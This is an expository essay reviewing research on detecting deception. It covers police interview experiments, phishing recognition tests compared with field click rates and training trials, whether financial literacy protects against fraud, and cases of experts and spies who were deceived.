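Thirty police officers, with an average of almost 22 years in the force, each questioned a student who either had or had not taken part in a mock drug deal. They prepared with a case file and a map of the area. Each officer also watched a recording of a colleague's interview. The officers were right in 17 of 30 cases (56.7%) in each role, a result that guessing could explain. Hartwig had expected them to do better than chance in both roles, and better still when they were watching.

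The identical scores are weak evidence that officers were equally accurate in both roles, because with only 30 judgements in each, a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment did put the same people in both roles, which is necessary for testing whether the best questioners are also the best watchers. But each officer made only one judgement in each role, which is almost no evidence of how good that officer was at either.

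According to Hartwig, earlier experiments with student judges, including one by Granhag and Strömwall, found that the people who watched were at least as accurate as the people who asked the questions. The questioners in those studies had to follow a script. The police officers didn't have to, but that freedom alone didn't help them much. The officers' interviews varied greatly in the number and type of questions they asked and in how often they interrupted.

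Knowing how to use evidence did help. In a later experiment, Hartwig and her colleagues gave 41 police trainees about three hours of training in holding back their evidence until the end of the interview. Another 41 received no such training. All 82 then questioned students, some of whom had committed a mock theft. The trained group judged 35 of their 41 suspects correctly (85.4%), compared with 23 of 41 (56.1%) for the untrained group.

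The trained interviewers first asked for an open account of the day, then asked specific questions related to the evidence without revealing it. A guilty suspect, like the man whose pass had opened the office door, may leave out or deny something he doesn't know the police have found, while an innocent one has little reason to. Sandham explains in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments* (2020) that the method relies on liars and truth-tellers thinking differently about how to convince the interviewer, although both are trying to appear honest.

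Training made the group better at telling lies from truths by giving them a basis for doing so. They were equally accurate on both, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Their accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1, nearly nine times the average in the literature.

Onlookers can use the same contradictions if they know what the evidence is. In another of Hartwig's experiments, students watched interviews in which the interviewer revealed the evidence either at the start or at the end. They were right about 61% of the time when it was revealed at the end and about 42% when it was revealed at the start. Students who watched Levine's expert interviewer also did far better than usual, so good questions help onlookers as well as the person asking them.

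Outside a police station, though, the target often knows things that an onlooker doesn't. A woman who gets a call from someone claiming to work for her bank knows which branch she opened her account at, when she last used her card and whether she has a loan. She can ask the caller about these and check the answers. A friend listening in couldn't tell whether they were right. Most experiments give the target no such knowledge, since the lies concern the speaker's opinions, past or whereabouts. They may therefore understate how well a target could do if she thought to ask.

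There is slight evidence that practice at questioning people also helps when watching someone else question them. Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004), in *Detecting true lies*, showed 99 police officers recordings of real suspects in police interviews. The officers were right about 65% of the time, according to Hartwig, and those who considered themselves more experienced at interviewing suspects tended to be more accurate. This could mean that a skill learned by facing liars carries over to watching them. But the officers rated their own experience, and the researchers did not test how well they detected lies when asking the questions themselves. Officers who were already good at judging suspects may also have chosen to do more interviews or been assigned them by their superiors.

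### What the target stands to lose

In most of these experiments, the target loses nothing by being fooled. A student who believes a false story about someone's most unpleasant job, for example, is no worse off. Only about 12% of the groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's review had any special incentive to detect lies. The liars usually have little at stake either, since an experimenter told them to lie.

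The liars in these experiments try to change their targets' beliefs, but not to take their money or get them to do anything. The experiments therefore show more about the effect of being in a conversation than about the effect of being someone's victim. Having something to lose might make people more careful, or it might give them a reason to want the lie to be true.

The experiments also prompt people to consider whether they are hearing a lie. Bond and DePaulo note that people accept much of what they hear in daily life without thinking about it, but laboratory judges can't because they have to give a verdict. The prompt probably raises suspicion more in targets than in onlookers. Someone asked to look over a friend's shoulder is often there to judge whether a message is genuine, while the friend is trying to sort out a payment or find a flat. If so, the difference in readiness to believe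 could be larger in ordinary life than the 0.26 standard deviations in the experiments.

Many frauds also begin without a conversation. The recipient of a fraudulent email doesn't have to reply quickly, keep a stranger comfortable or worry about calling anyone a liar to their face, and the sender can't adjust the story in response to a frown. If only conversation made targets more trusting, people should judge an email sent to them much as they judge one sent to somebody else.

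## Do people who recognise scams in a test resist the ones sent to them?

With email, researchers can fairly easily give the same people a recognition test and a field test. The deceptive messages are usually "phishing" emails, which are meant to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. If people's relative skill carries over, those who best tell phishing from genuine emails in the recognition test should also click least on the harmless imitations that researchers send them in the field test.

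People differ enough at sorting emails to make this comparison worthwhile, which may not be true of judging strangers' statements. In *Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019), 250 people each judged 38 emails, half of them phishing. They were right 67% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points. With 38 emails, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points. Because variances add, rather than standard deviations, real differences between people account for about 8 points as well.

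### Studies that found no link

Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, compared people's ability to recognise scams with records from their home computers. The 98 volunteers, mainly students and retirees, came from the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-running research project whose participants had agreed to run software that logged their browsing, installed programs and much else.

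For the recognition test, volunteers had a short cartoon lesson on phishing, then played an employee of an invented company. They said whether each email in the employee's inbox was phishing and what they would do with it. How well they told phishing from legitimate emails was unrelated to the malicious software, web addresses or files recorded in the computer logs. It correlated with their scores on a questionnaire about the security habits they intended to follow.

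However, malicious files are a poor measure of who falls for phishing. They can arrive with a free game or a pirated film, without any email. People who had installed more programs were more likely to have them, which suggests that downloads were an important source. Virus scanners flagged files on 84 of the 93 computers with usable records, leaving only nine clean computers for comparison. Because bugs in the logging software made counts of the files unreliable, the researchers recorded only whether each computer had any.

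Canfield and colleagues reanalysed these data in 2019 and found one link. People whose confidence was a better guide to which of their answers were right were less likely to have malicious files (r = −0.27). Knowing when to be unsure may protect people, but the researchers tested several measures of confidence against several outcomes, and the result depends on the same nine clean computers.

Crgol and Vrhovec (2024), in *Recognition of genuine and phishing emails may not be associated with response*, measured an outcome much closer to the skill. They surveyed 135 students at a Slovenian university on how well they recognised example phishing and genuine emails. They also ran a simulated attack on the students and recorded who clicked on the link and who then tried to download a file. Neither response was significantly associated with recognising either kind of email.

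Crgol and Vrhovec conclude that researchers should avoid using recognition in their studies because it has little practical merit. They add that their results seriously undermine the assumptions behind current phishing training. These are strong conclusions for a study of 135 people, which could easily miss a real link.

*Using phishing experiments and scenario-based surveys to understand security behaviours in practice* (Rocha Flores, Holm and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study in three organisations, also found no correlation between survey answers and responses to simulated phishing. In the survey, employees reported how they would behave in various scenarios, so their answers may show more about how well people predict their own behaviour than about how well they recognise a fraud.

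### A study that found a link

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested 182 adults in Florida aged 18 to 90. They told participants the study was about how well people "understand themselves and others". For 30 days, the researchers sent two fake phishing emails a day to each person's own email account, addressed by first name. Participants took the recognition test only afterwards, so it couldn't put them on their guard. They rated 40 emails, half of them phishing, on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", and the researchers calculated each person's d′.

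People with a lower d′ tended to be more susceptible to the fakes in their own inboxes (r = −0.21, p = 0.006). This is the best direct evidence that people who are better at recognising scams also tend to be better at resisting them. The correlation is weak, however, and with 182 people, the 95% interval for its size runs from about 0.07 to 0.34. If both scores followed normal curves, about 57 of every 100 people in the better half on the recognition test would also be in the more resistant half in the field, compared with 50 if the scores were unrelated.

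Older participants did worse on both tests, so age probably explains some of the correlation, but not all of it, without any skill carrying over. Judging from the reported effects, age correlated at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 with each score after adjusting for factors such as education and computer literacy. That alone would produce a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.09 between the two scores. Poorer working memory also went with worse scores on both tests, but only among older people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Familiarity with computers may have helped on both tests too, though it could well be part of the skill of spotting phishing.

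The field score was crude. Participants got one point for opening at least one of the 60 fake emails, one for clicking on at least one link and one for entering information at least once, so somebody who clicked once in a month got the same score as somebody who clicked every day. Opening an email is also a weak sign of being fooled, since people often have to open a message to see what is wrong with it.

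### Emails that work in both settings

Before this study, the best evidence that laboratory tests were related to real phishing came from *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* (Hakim, Ebner and colleagues, 2020). In it, 97 undergraduates rated how suspicious various emails looked. The emails included 84 fakes that the research group had already sent to 158 other people, who did not know that anyone was trying to fool them. Fakes that had received more clicks in the field tended to look less suspicious to the students (rank correlation −0.22, p = 0.048).

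This correlation is across emails, so it doesn't show whether the people who spot scams in the laboratory also resist them at home. Suppose a fake delivery notice fools four people in ten in both places, and a badly spelled lottery prize email fools one in ten in both. The delivery notice fools more people in each place, but the people it fools at home could all have spotted it in the laboratory, so the correlation would be just as strong if nobody's skill carried over.

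Hakim and colleagues say this themselves, and note that researchers would have to test the same people in both settings to learn whether the test predicts an individual's susceptibility. Their result is still useful to anyone designing a recognition test, because it suggests that the emails that look convincing in the test are, to some extent, the ones people click on in real life. But even that evidence is thin, since each fake email had gone to only about 40 people, and 40 of the 84 had attracted no clicks.

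### How a real link can go missing

Noisy scores can hide a real link between two tests. Psychologists call the quality of a measure its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people instead of luck or passing circumstances. Unreliable measures shrink a correlation in a predictable way:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

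Suppose that skill at recognising phishing and the lasting tendency to resist it have a true correlation of 0.5. If the recognition test has a reliability of 0.8 and the field test one of 0.2, the researcher should expect to see:

0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 135 people would get a statistically significant result only about 64% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for all three studies that measured both scam recognition and something people did or suffered in real life.

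| Study | People | Real-life outcome | Result | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canfield and colleagues | 98 | Malicious software, web addresses or files in computer logs | No link | 51% |
| Crgol and Vrhovec | 135 | Clicking, then trying to download a file | No significant link | 64% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 182 | Opening, clicking or entering information over 30 days | r = −0.21 | 77% |

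If the correlation were 0.2 in all three studies, the chance that all of them would detect it would be about one in four, so chance alone could explain why their results conflict. A reliability of 0.8 for the recognition test may also be too high, since the reliability of people's overall accuracy was only 0.59 in the 2019 reanalysis. If the test's reliability were 0.6, a study of 135 people would have about an even chance of detecting the correlation.

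A reliability of 0.2 for the field test may seem very low, but a test that consists of one fake email can easily do worse. Imagine a company where half the staff click on 2% of phishing emails and the other half on 18%. This is a ninefold difference in risk, and the average click rate is 10%. The company sends everyone one fake. Reliability is the variance between people's true click rates divided by the total variance of the outcome:

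0.08² / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.07

Most of the risky half don't click on this email, so the outcome hardly distinguishes them from the cautious half. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the recognition test had a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.12. A study of 135 people would detect it only about 28% of the time. Yet about 7% of people in the better half on the recognition test would click, compared with about 13% in the worse half, a difference employers would care about.

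Sending more fake emails makes the results much more reliable if researchers count every click. In the same company, reliability would rise to about 0.43 with ten emails and about 0.82 with 60. But if researchers sent 60 and recorded only whether each person had ever clicked, reliability would fall to about 0.18, because 70% of the cautious half and nearly all of the risky half would have clicked at least once. The loss is smaller when clicks are rarer. Still, the scoring in the Florida study may have made the link look weaker than it is.

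A much larger study also suggests that one response is a poor guide to the next. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated phishing campaigns involving more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health in California over eight months in 2023. In a typical campaign about 10% of recipients clicked, but over 56% of employees clicked at least once. Avoiding one fake did not strongly predict what an employee would do later.

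If every employee had the same 10% chance of clicking each month, 57% to 65% would have clicked at least once in eight to ten emails. The real figure is close to this, so the clicks did not come mainly from a small group of gullible people. The comparison is rough because some fake emails fooled many more people than others.

People can misuse the formula to explain away a disappointing result by assuming that the outcome was unreliable. For the Florida correlation of 0.21, reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would imply a true correlation of about 0.61, while reliabilities of 0.8 for both tests would imply 0.26. Choosing between these figures requires measuring how consistent the same people are from one set of fakes to another.

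Even a high true correlation between recognising scams in a test and resisting real ones would be a limited guide to how someone will respond to a particular email, because it describes a tendency over many messages. When a single response is unreliable, it depends heavily on things that change from day to day, such as how tired the reader is or whether she is expecting a parcel. Troy Hunt, for example, was jet-lagged when he fell for a phishing email.

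Field tests of this kind also count only responses to fake emails, so people who respond to few of them may be wary of email in general. The spread of scores in the recognition experiments with Kelly Harmon's inbox implies a correlation of about −0.4 between accuracy on phishing emails and accuracy on genuine ones, meaning that people who caught more of the phishing emails tended to reject more of the genuine ones.

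### Knowing that it is a test

Recognition tests may overstate everyone's ability to spot scams, because test-takers know to look for them. *Phishing for the Truth* asked 117 people to manage 50 emails while playing a role, and told only half of them that the study was about phishing.

The informed group managed the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones, not just more inclined to call emails phishing, which suggests that the uninformed group had knowledge they weren't using. Since both groups were playing a role, the difference came from the warning and not from being the target. This implies that people detect phishing less well in an ordinary inbox, where no warning comes first, than in a recognition test. The people who do best in the test could also differ from those who do best in their own inbox,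 if some are good at examining an email when told to but rarely think to do it themselves.

In Canfield's 2016 experiments, people performed differently when judging messages than when deciding how to respond to them, although other changes to the task made no difference.

A small simulated attack shows how people can notice the signs of a scam and still comply. *When Trust Overrides Caution* (2025) describes a "spear-phishing" campaign that sent individually tailored messages to 41 members of the public. Of the 20 participants aged 18 to 25, 65% entered personal information on a fake website, as did 90% of the 21 aged 65 or over. With so few people, the difference between the age groups could be due to chance.

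Some participants noticed signs of a possible scam but dismissed them because they trusted the sender and believed that nobody could impersonate someone they knew. They might have given the right answer in a recognition test, where they would have had no relationship with the sender and only the suspicious details to go on. The study had no onlookers and no separate recognition test, so it can't show how often trust leads people to ignore warning signs they would otherwise have heeded. It does show that people sometimes fall for an email even after noticing something wrong with it.

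The high response rates in this study also fit with Rocha Flores and colleagues' finding that simulated attacks were more likely to succeed when the emails contained more information about the employee. Most recognition tests use emails that could have gone to almost anyone, or that belong to an invented person like Kelly Harmon. These tests may therefore be a better guide to who resists mass phishing than to who resists an attacker who has researched the target.

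### What training changes

If recognition protects people, teaching them to recognise phishing should reduce how often they click. Randomised trials of training can test this without the problem that age or computer experience might affect both scores, but only if the training improves recognition.

Training may not make people better at spotting scams. In *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), 106 younger and 108 older adults judged two sets of 24 emails, half of them scams. Between the sets, one group read about common features of scam emails, while another read about the features, typed them out and then had to find them in three examples. A control group saw the same examples without any lesson. Neither kind of training improved the ability of either age group to tell scams from genuine emails, but trained participants became more willing to call an email a scam.

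That shift in threshold might still save people money, but it would look like an improvement in skill in a field test that counted only clicks on fakes.

UC San Diego Health randomly assigned each employee in the trial to one of five groups. In four groups, employees who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw a training page. The groups' pages differed in whether they were interactive and whether they referred to the email the employee had clicked on. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error message. Overall, training lowered the failure rate by just under two percentage points. The failure rate varied far more with the choice of email, from 1–2% for some to around 30% for others.

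This is good evidence that the training as delivered did little. It is weaker evidence about whether recognition carries over, because most employees barely looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed less than 24% of them. Ho and colleagues found that employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later fake, but they warn that people who finish a lesson may differ from those who close it. Employees who completed more non-interactive sessions were more likely to fail later.

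The organisation also required every employee to take a general security course once a year. How recently employees had completed it was not significantly related to whether they clicked. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the trial, but any large benefit that faded over the year should have shown up.

In *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees and reached the conclusion in the title. They compared more than one form of training and accounted for the difficulty of the fake phishing messages, using a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With a sample this large, they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit. As in the San Diego trial, though, click rates alone can't show whether training failed because people learned nothing or because they didn't use what they had learned.

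Earlier research had made training look more promising. According to Ho and colleagues, laboratory studies generally found that people scored higher on security quizzes and identified phishing messages more accurately after training, though in some studies the improvement disappeared within months. Several field studies also reported that employees clicked on fewer simulated phishing messages over time, but some had no untrained control group, so the later messages may just have been easier to spot.

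Ho and colleagues also describe two trials, led by Lain, that did include a comparison group. In the larger trial, with about 14,000 employees over 15 months, those who received training after clicking failed tests more often than those who received none. In the later, smaller trial, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that warned of consequences for failing future tests. Those emails didn't teach anyone how to recognise a fraud. If they worked as well as training, the employees who benefited probably already knew enough and needed a reason to use that knowledge when an email arrived.

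## Fraud victims and other experts deceived in their own field

Victims of real fraud can lose their savings, while people who click on a researcher's fake email lose nothing, so fraud victims provide better evidence on what happens when the target has something at stake. Researchers have asked whether knowing about the subject of the fraud, such as investments or betting, helps these people. One well-known answer is that it makes them more likely to be deceived.

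*The psychology of scams* (2009), which psychologists at the University of Exeter wrote for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer regulator, concludes that victims often know more than average about the subject of the scam, and that this knowledge can increase their risk. The psychologists attribute this to overconfidence. Someone who has bought shares for years trusts his first impression of an offer, then focuses mostly on whatever supports it. In its announcement of the research, *Email is an increasingly common method of sending scams*, the university was a little more cautious, saying that this "may" happen.

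### Where the claim comes from

The Exeter team's finding about background knowledge comes from only one of their four studies. In that study, they interviewed 30 people who had come forward as scam victims and focused on the 25 who had lost money. Some of these victims explained their decision by pointing to what they already knew. One had dealt with London stockbrokers and assumed the scammer was another one. Another had worked in the fuel industry for years and did not doubt a scam involving an alternative fuel.

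The interviews are reasonable evidence that familiarity can put people at ease. They can't show that victims know more than other people, because the team didn't interview non-victims for comparison. Not every victim knew the field. One person who lost about £6,000 to a fake racing tipster claimed to know nothing about betting.

The other studies add very little on this point. In one, the team used a computer to analyse the wording of 583 scam messages. In another, they sent out two rounds of questionnaires and got 103 and 116 usable replies. The later questionnaire asked people how much they knew about the subject of the scam, but the team reported no separate result for that question. The team also posted 10,000 imitation prize-draw letters in two formats and got 422 and 525 usable replies, but the questionnaire sent with those letters didn't ask about background knowledge.

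The team had expected the effect because Shadel and Pak (2007) had already reported it in *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*. The 2007 study compared known victims with non-victims, which is a better design. According to a summary by the Stanford Center on Longevity, victims of investment fraud were more likely to be financially literate, married, male and college-educated, and to earn at least $35,000 a year. But people who never invest are unlikely to become victims of investment fraud. If the comparison group contained many of them, the victims would look knowledgeable because investors tend to know more about finance than people who don't invest.

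*Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (DeLiema, Shadel and Pak, 2020) compared 214 victims of investment fraud with 813 general investors. The victims were older, more often male and more materialistic. They traded shares more often, and had bought more investments through unsolicited calls, emails, television advertisements and "free lunch" seminars. They were less likely to invest on the recommendation of someone they knew.

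These are mostly differences in behaviour, and they affect how many fraudsters a person meets. ThinkAdvisor's *Are some people more susceptible to investment fraud than others?* (2017) describes a survey by AARP, the American organisation for older people, in which victims also reported more targeted calls and emails from brokers than regular investors did.

### Exposure and susceptibility

People have to meet a fraud before they can fall for it, so the chance of becoming a victim is the product of two other chances:

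P(victim) = P(approached) × P(falls for it, if approached)

A person's exposure to fraud is their chance of being approached. Their susceptibility is their chance of being deceived once approached, and only this measures how well they resist deception.

Suppose that fraudsters approach 10% of novices and fool 20% of those they approach. They approach 30% of experts, who have more money and have given their details to more brokers, but fool only 10% of those they approach.

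| | Exposure | Susceptibility | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Experts | 30% | 10% | 3% |

The experts are half as easy to fool as the novices, but they are victims 1.5 times as often because they are more exposed to fraud. If the town had equal numbers of each, 60% of its victims would be experts, and a researcher who interviewed those victims might well conclude that expertise is dangerous. In general, experts will be victims more often than novices whenever the gap in exposure (here a factor of three) is larger than the gap in susceptibility (here a factor of two).

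The Exeter team's methods show how knowledge of a subject and exposure to fraud can go together. The team bought two mailing lists for its imitation letters, one of them made up of people described as having taken part in postal lotteries. A fraudster could buy a similar list. Everybody on it would have some experience of prize draws, so that experience would predict who received the letter even if it had no effect on who believed it.

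In the 2015 China Household Finance Survey, about 57% of residents said they had encountered fraud, and about 6% of those, or roughly 3.6% of all residents, had lost money. Because fraud attempts are so common and losses so rare, a modest difference in susceptibility is easy to miss.

Exposure to fraud attempts sometimes matters in its own right. If learning about shares leads people to open accounts, subscribe to newsletters and take calls from brokers, it may increase their total risk of fraud even while it makes them harder to fool. A person deciding whether to take up trading should care about that total risk, but to find out whether skill protects a target, we need to know about susceptibility.

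### What the surveys find

Financial literacy, an understanding of matters such as interest, risk and diversification, is the type of expertise that researchers have measured most often. Hanoch and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare* and found very mixed results. In some studies financially literate people suffer less fraud, in others they suffer more, and several find no relationship.

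Some of the confusion comes from how researchers measure fraud detection. In *Financial Literacy and Fraud Detection*, Engels, Kumar and Philip (2019) analysed a survey of 5,698 American adults and found that an increase of one standard deviation in financial knowledge raised the probability of detecting fraud by three percentage points. They counted a fraud as detected if a respondent reported that someone had used, or tried to use, one of their accounts without permission in the past five years, but the survey included no test of the ability to detect fraud.

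Another researcher could have used the same answers to count victims. Nobody with the lowest knowledge score answered "yes", compared with nearly 37% of those with the highest. Either the most knowledgeable people notice far more of the fraud that happens to them, or more of it happens to them. Engels and colleagues assumed that everyone was about equally likely to be a target, which leaves only the first explanation. They found the same pattern among people with few financial products and people with many. This gives some support to their assumption, but two people with the same number of products may use them very differently, with one shopping online every day and the other twice a year.

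It is also unclear whether these respondents were targets of deception. A thief who pays with a stolen card number is trying to deceive the shop or the bank. The cardholder who later notices the payment on a statement has been harmed by the deception, but the thief did not need to deceive the cardholder.

Rey-Ares and colleagues (2024), in *The role of financial literacy in consumer financial fraud exposure (via email)*, surveyed 6,207 people in Spain and measured exposure to fraud separately from victimisation. Those who knew more about finance reported more exposure to fraud by email, but their knowledge did not protect them from becoming victims. The researchers had predicted no link between knowledge and exposure, because fraudsters can't see how much a stranger knows about finance. One explanation is that people can only report the fraudulent emails they recognised, so some of the extra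 "exposure" may be better detection. If so, surveys can't cleanly separate exposure from the ability to detect fraud.

The benefit looks clearer in *Financial literacy and fraud vulnerability in digital finance* (2026), which uses American data from 2024. People with higher financial literacy were significantly less likely to have experienced fraud and were also more aware of attempted scams.

Perhaps the most puzzling results come from the China Household Finance Survey, from which researchers drew different conclusions. Wei, Peng and Wu (2021), in *Financial literacy and fraud detection*, found that people with higher financial literacy were better at detecting fraud. According to Hanoch and colleagues, Du and Chen used the same data in 2023 to study who became a victim, and found that victimisation was highest among people with low or high financial literacy and lowest among those in between.

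*Association of Financial Literacy and Risk Preference With Fraud Exposure and Victimization* (2022) also analyses the 2015 survey, covering 22,121 people aged 50 and over. People with higher financial literacy reported more exposure to fraud and more victimisation. Victims were 46.5% more common at the highest level of literacy than at the lowest.

The formula shows how all of this could be true at once. In the next table, whose numbers are invented, people become harder to fool at every step up in literacy:

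| Financial literacy | Exposure | Susceptibility | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 10% | 4.0% |
| Middle | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| High | 80% | 4.5% | 3.6% |

The share of victims is still U-shaped, because the most literate people encounter so many more frauds. Similarly, if fraudsters approached the most literate over-fifties more than about one and a half times as often as the least literate, the most literate would be harder to fool. But this only shows that the results are compatible with a protective effect. A U-shape could also appear if some highly literate people were so confident that they stopped checking.

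Summaries of Lokanan and Liu's 2021 study of more than 4,500 investors disagree about what it found. Hanoch and colleagues report that the less literate investors were less likely to be victims, while Rey-Ares and colleagues cite the study for the opposite result. The study shouldn't count as evidence for either side until someone checks the data.

### Wealth, reporting and reverse causation

Wealth can link financial knowledge to fraud exposure, because rich people have more reason to learn about investments and fraudsters have more to gain from targeting them. Hanoch and colleagues cite British official figures from 2016 showing that people with a household income of £50,000 were almost twice as likely to report being victims as those with less than £10,000. Researchers can adjust for income, but income doesn't include much of what fraudsters are after, such as a pension pot or the proceeds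 of a house sale.

More money doesn't always mean more risk, however. In *Credit Constraints and Fraud Victimization*, Gao, Ma and Xu (2021) studied urban families in a Chinese household survey and found that those who had trouble borrowing were more likely to become fraud victims and lost more money. The researchers attribute this partly to these families' stronger preference for money now and partly to their greater need to make new contacts.

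Surveys also miss the frauds that victims don't know about. Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. In November 2008, a month before his arrest, nearly all his clients would have said they had never been victims of fraud. People who understand finance may find out sooner when an investment is a fraud, which would make them look like more frequent victims. But experts may also be more ashamed to admit it. Official complaints are even less complete, since by some estimates close to 90% of victims never report to any agency.

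Finally, most of these surveys measure people's knowledge after the fraud has happened. Someone who has lost money on a worthless bond may read about bonds as a result and then do well on a quiz about them, in which case the fraud produced the knowledge. There is slight evidence of this kind of learning in the questionnaires for the Office of Fair Trading. People who had nearly fallen for a scam tended to agree slightly more than actual victims with statements typical of vulnerable people, and the researchers suspected that the victims had become more careful. Most of these differences were small enough to be chance. A proper test would measure people's knowledge first and then follow them for several years.

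### When everyone meets the same fraud

Experimenters can avoid the problem of exposure by showing everyone the same fraud, as Anderson did in 2016 with fraudulent advertisements. Engels and colleagues report that people who understood financial markets better were better at identifying the frauds, and Hanoch and colleagues add that they were less inclined to respond.

In other experiments, however, McAlvanah and colleagues found in 2015 that people who were better with numbers gave more credence to implausible advertisements, and in 2018 Wood and colleagues found no link between skill with numbers and willingness to answer a fake sweepstakes letter.

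Unlike the surveys, which do not separate how susceptible people are to fraud from how often they encounter it, these experiments hold exposure constant. But the surveys concern people who were really targets, and someone rating an advertisement for a researcher is much closer to an onlooker. Anderson's result is therefore fairly good evidence that financial knowledge helps people recognise a fraud, but much weaker evidence that it would help them when their own money was at stake.

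A 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues came closer to a real fraud. They contacted 644 older adults, told them about a security breach at an invented government agency and asked for personal information. About 16% provided it, and another 15% engaged with the caller but did not provide it. Neither education nor income predicted who was vulnerable. If educated or wealthy people were much easier to fool, the results should have shown it. This suggests that they report more fraud in surveys at least partly because they are exposed to more of it. The experiment did not test expertise in fraud, which few of the participants are likely to have had.

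In 2023, DeLiema, Li and Mottola studied nearly 1,400 Americans and Canadians, all of whom had reported a scam, and examined different types of scam separately. Rey-Ares and colleagues count this among the studies in which financial knowledge helped people avoid becoming victims. Other risk factors varied with the type of scam. Men were at greater risk only from scams that offered an opportunity, such as a get-rich-quick scheme. People who couldn't have covered an emergency bill of $2,000 were also more likely to fall for these scams.

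Financial knowledge probably helps more against some frauds than others. A promise of 20% a year without risk should alarm anyone who understands investments, but that understanding is of little use against a caller who claims to be a police officer with a warrant. Hanoch and colleagues suggest that knowing how scammers persuade people and use technology may matter more in such cases. *Exposed to Scams* (2025), from the FINRA Foundation, an American charity for investor education, also treats knowledge of scams as separate from financial literacy, and mentions several studies in which such knowledge helped to protect people. An accountant could therefore know a great deal about finance but very little about scams.

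The Exeter team blamed overconfidence, and some evidence supports this. Gamble and colleagues, using data from an American study of ageing, found in 2013 that people who were overconfident about their financial knowledge were more susceptible to scams. The Spanish survey found no such link with victimisation. These studies measure overconfidence as the amount by which people overestimate what they know, so if two people are equally sure of themselves, the one who knows more is less overconfident. A link between overconfidence and fraud therefore suggests that people are more at risk when they overestimate their knowledge, not that real knowledge makes them easier to fool.

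The studies that control for exposure suggest that financial knowledge gives some protection against frauds that make financial claims, though probably not much. None of them shows convincingly that it makes people more vulnerable to these frauds.

### Greenspan, Cowles and Hunt

Stories about deceived experts can't show how often expertise fails, but they are more informative when the fraud involved the expert's own field.

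Psychologist Stephen Greenspan's *Annals of Gullibility*, a book about why people are duped, came out within weeks of Madoff's arrest. Greenspan had lost a good part of his retirement savings in the scheme, through a fund that passed its clients' money on to Madoff. In a Wall Street Journal essay shortly afterwards, he explained that he knew very little about finance and had relied on people who seemed to know more.

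He was an expert on gullibility but not on hedge funds. He also heard the lie second-hand, and even a perfect lie detector would find no sign of lying in an adviser who recommended a fraudulent fund in good faith. Knowing that Madoff's returns were too smooth to be real might have helped. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos worked this out around 2000, after his employer asked him to design a product that could compete with Madoff's, and he repeatedly warned the American regulator. Markopolos was an onlooker with no money in the scheme, but he also had the right training and had tried to reproduce the figures, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these advantages mattered most.

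In *The Day I Put $50000 in a Shoe Box* (New York magazine, 2024), the financial advice columnist Charlotte Cowles describes how she was defrauded. In October 2023, a caller who claimed to be from Amazon transferred her to a supposed Federal Trade Commission official, who transferred her to a supposed CIA officer. The man on the phone knew her address and Social Security number, and knew that her two-year-old son was playing in the living room. She put $50,000 in a shoe box and handed it through the window of a car.

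Cowles wrote about money for a living, but the callers told her that she was in danger rather than offering her an investment. They ordered her not to tell anyone, including her husband. Her brother and her best friend are both lawyers, and either might have quickly recognised the scam. She calls it "painfully obvious in retrospect", but she already knew it was a scam when she wrote that, so her remark doesn't prove that she would have spotted it as an onlooker.

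Troy Hunt, the security specialist who fell for a phishing email, fits the description of an expert deceived in his own field much better. He had resisted many others before it, and this matters because small risks add up. If someone falls for each phishing email with probability p, the chance of falling for at least one out of n is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an expert falls for one phishing email in 1,000. After receiving 1,000 of them, he has a 63% chance of having fallen for at least one. A novice who falls for one in 100 but has received only 50 has a 39% chance. The expert is more likely to have been deceived at least once, even though he is ten times less likely to fall for any given email. If both have been deceived, people will hear about the expert's case rather than the novice's.

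### Spies who were fooled by spies

Intelligence services are a useful test because they practise deception themselves. The American scholar Barton Whaley studied military deception in twentieth-century wars and argued in *Stratagem* (1969) that deceivers nearly always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception. If he was right, knowing how to deceive does little to protect people from being deceived.

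Two operations from the Second World War seem to support him. In the Double-Cross system, the British security service MI5 controlled German agents in Britain and used them to send false reports to the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. The best known of them, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo, invented more than two dozen sub-agents. Three days after the Normandy landings in June 1944, he reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans continued to trust him and awarded him the Iron Cross.

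Meanwhile, the Abwehr was playing much the same trick on the British in the Netherlands, in an operation known as the Englandspiel, or "England game". In March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent British-trained agents into occupied Europe. They made him keep transmitting to London. Lauwers left out his security check, a deliberate mistake meant to show he was free, but SOE carried on as if nothing were wrong. Over the following months it dropped about fifty agents into German hands, and the Germans later killed most of them.

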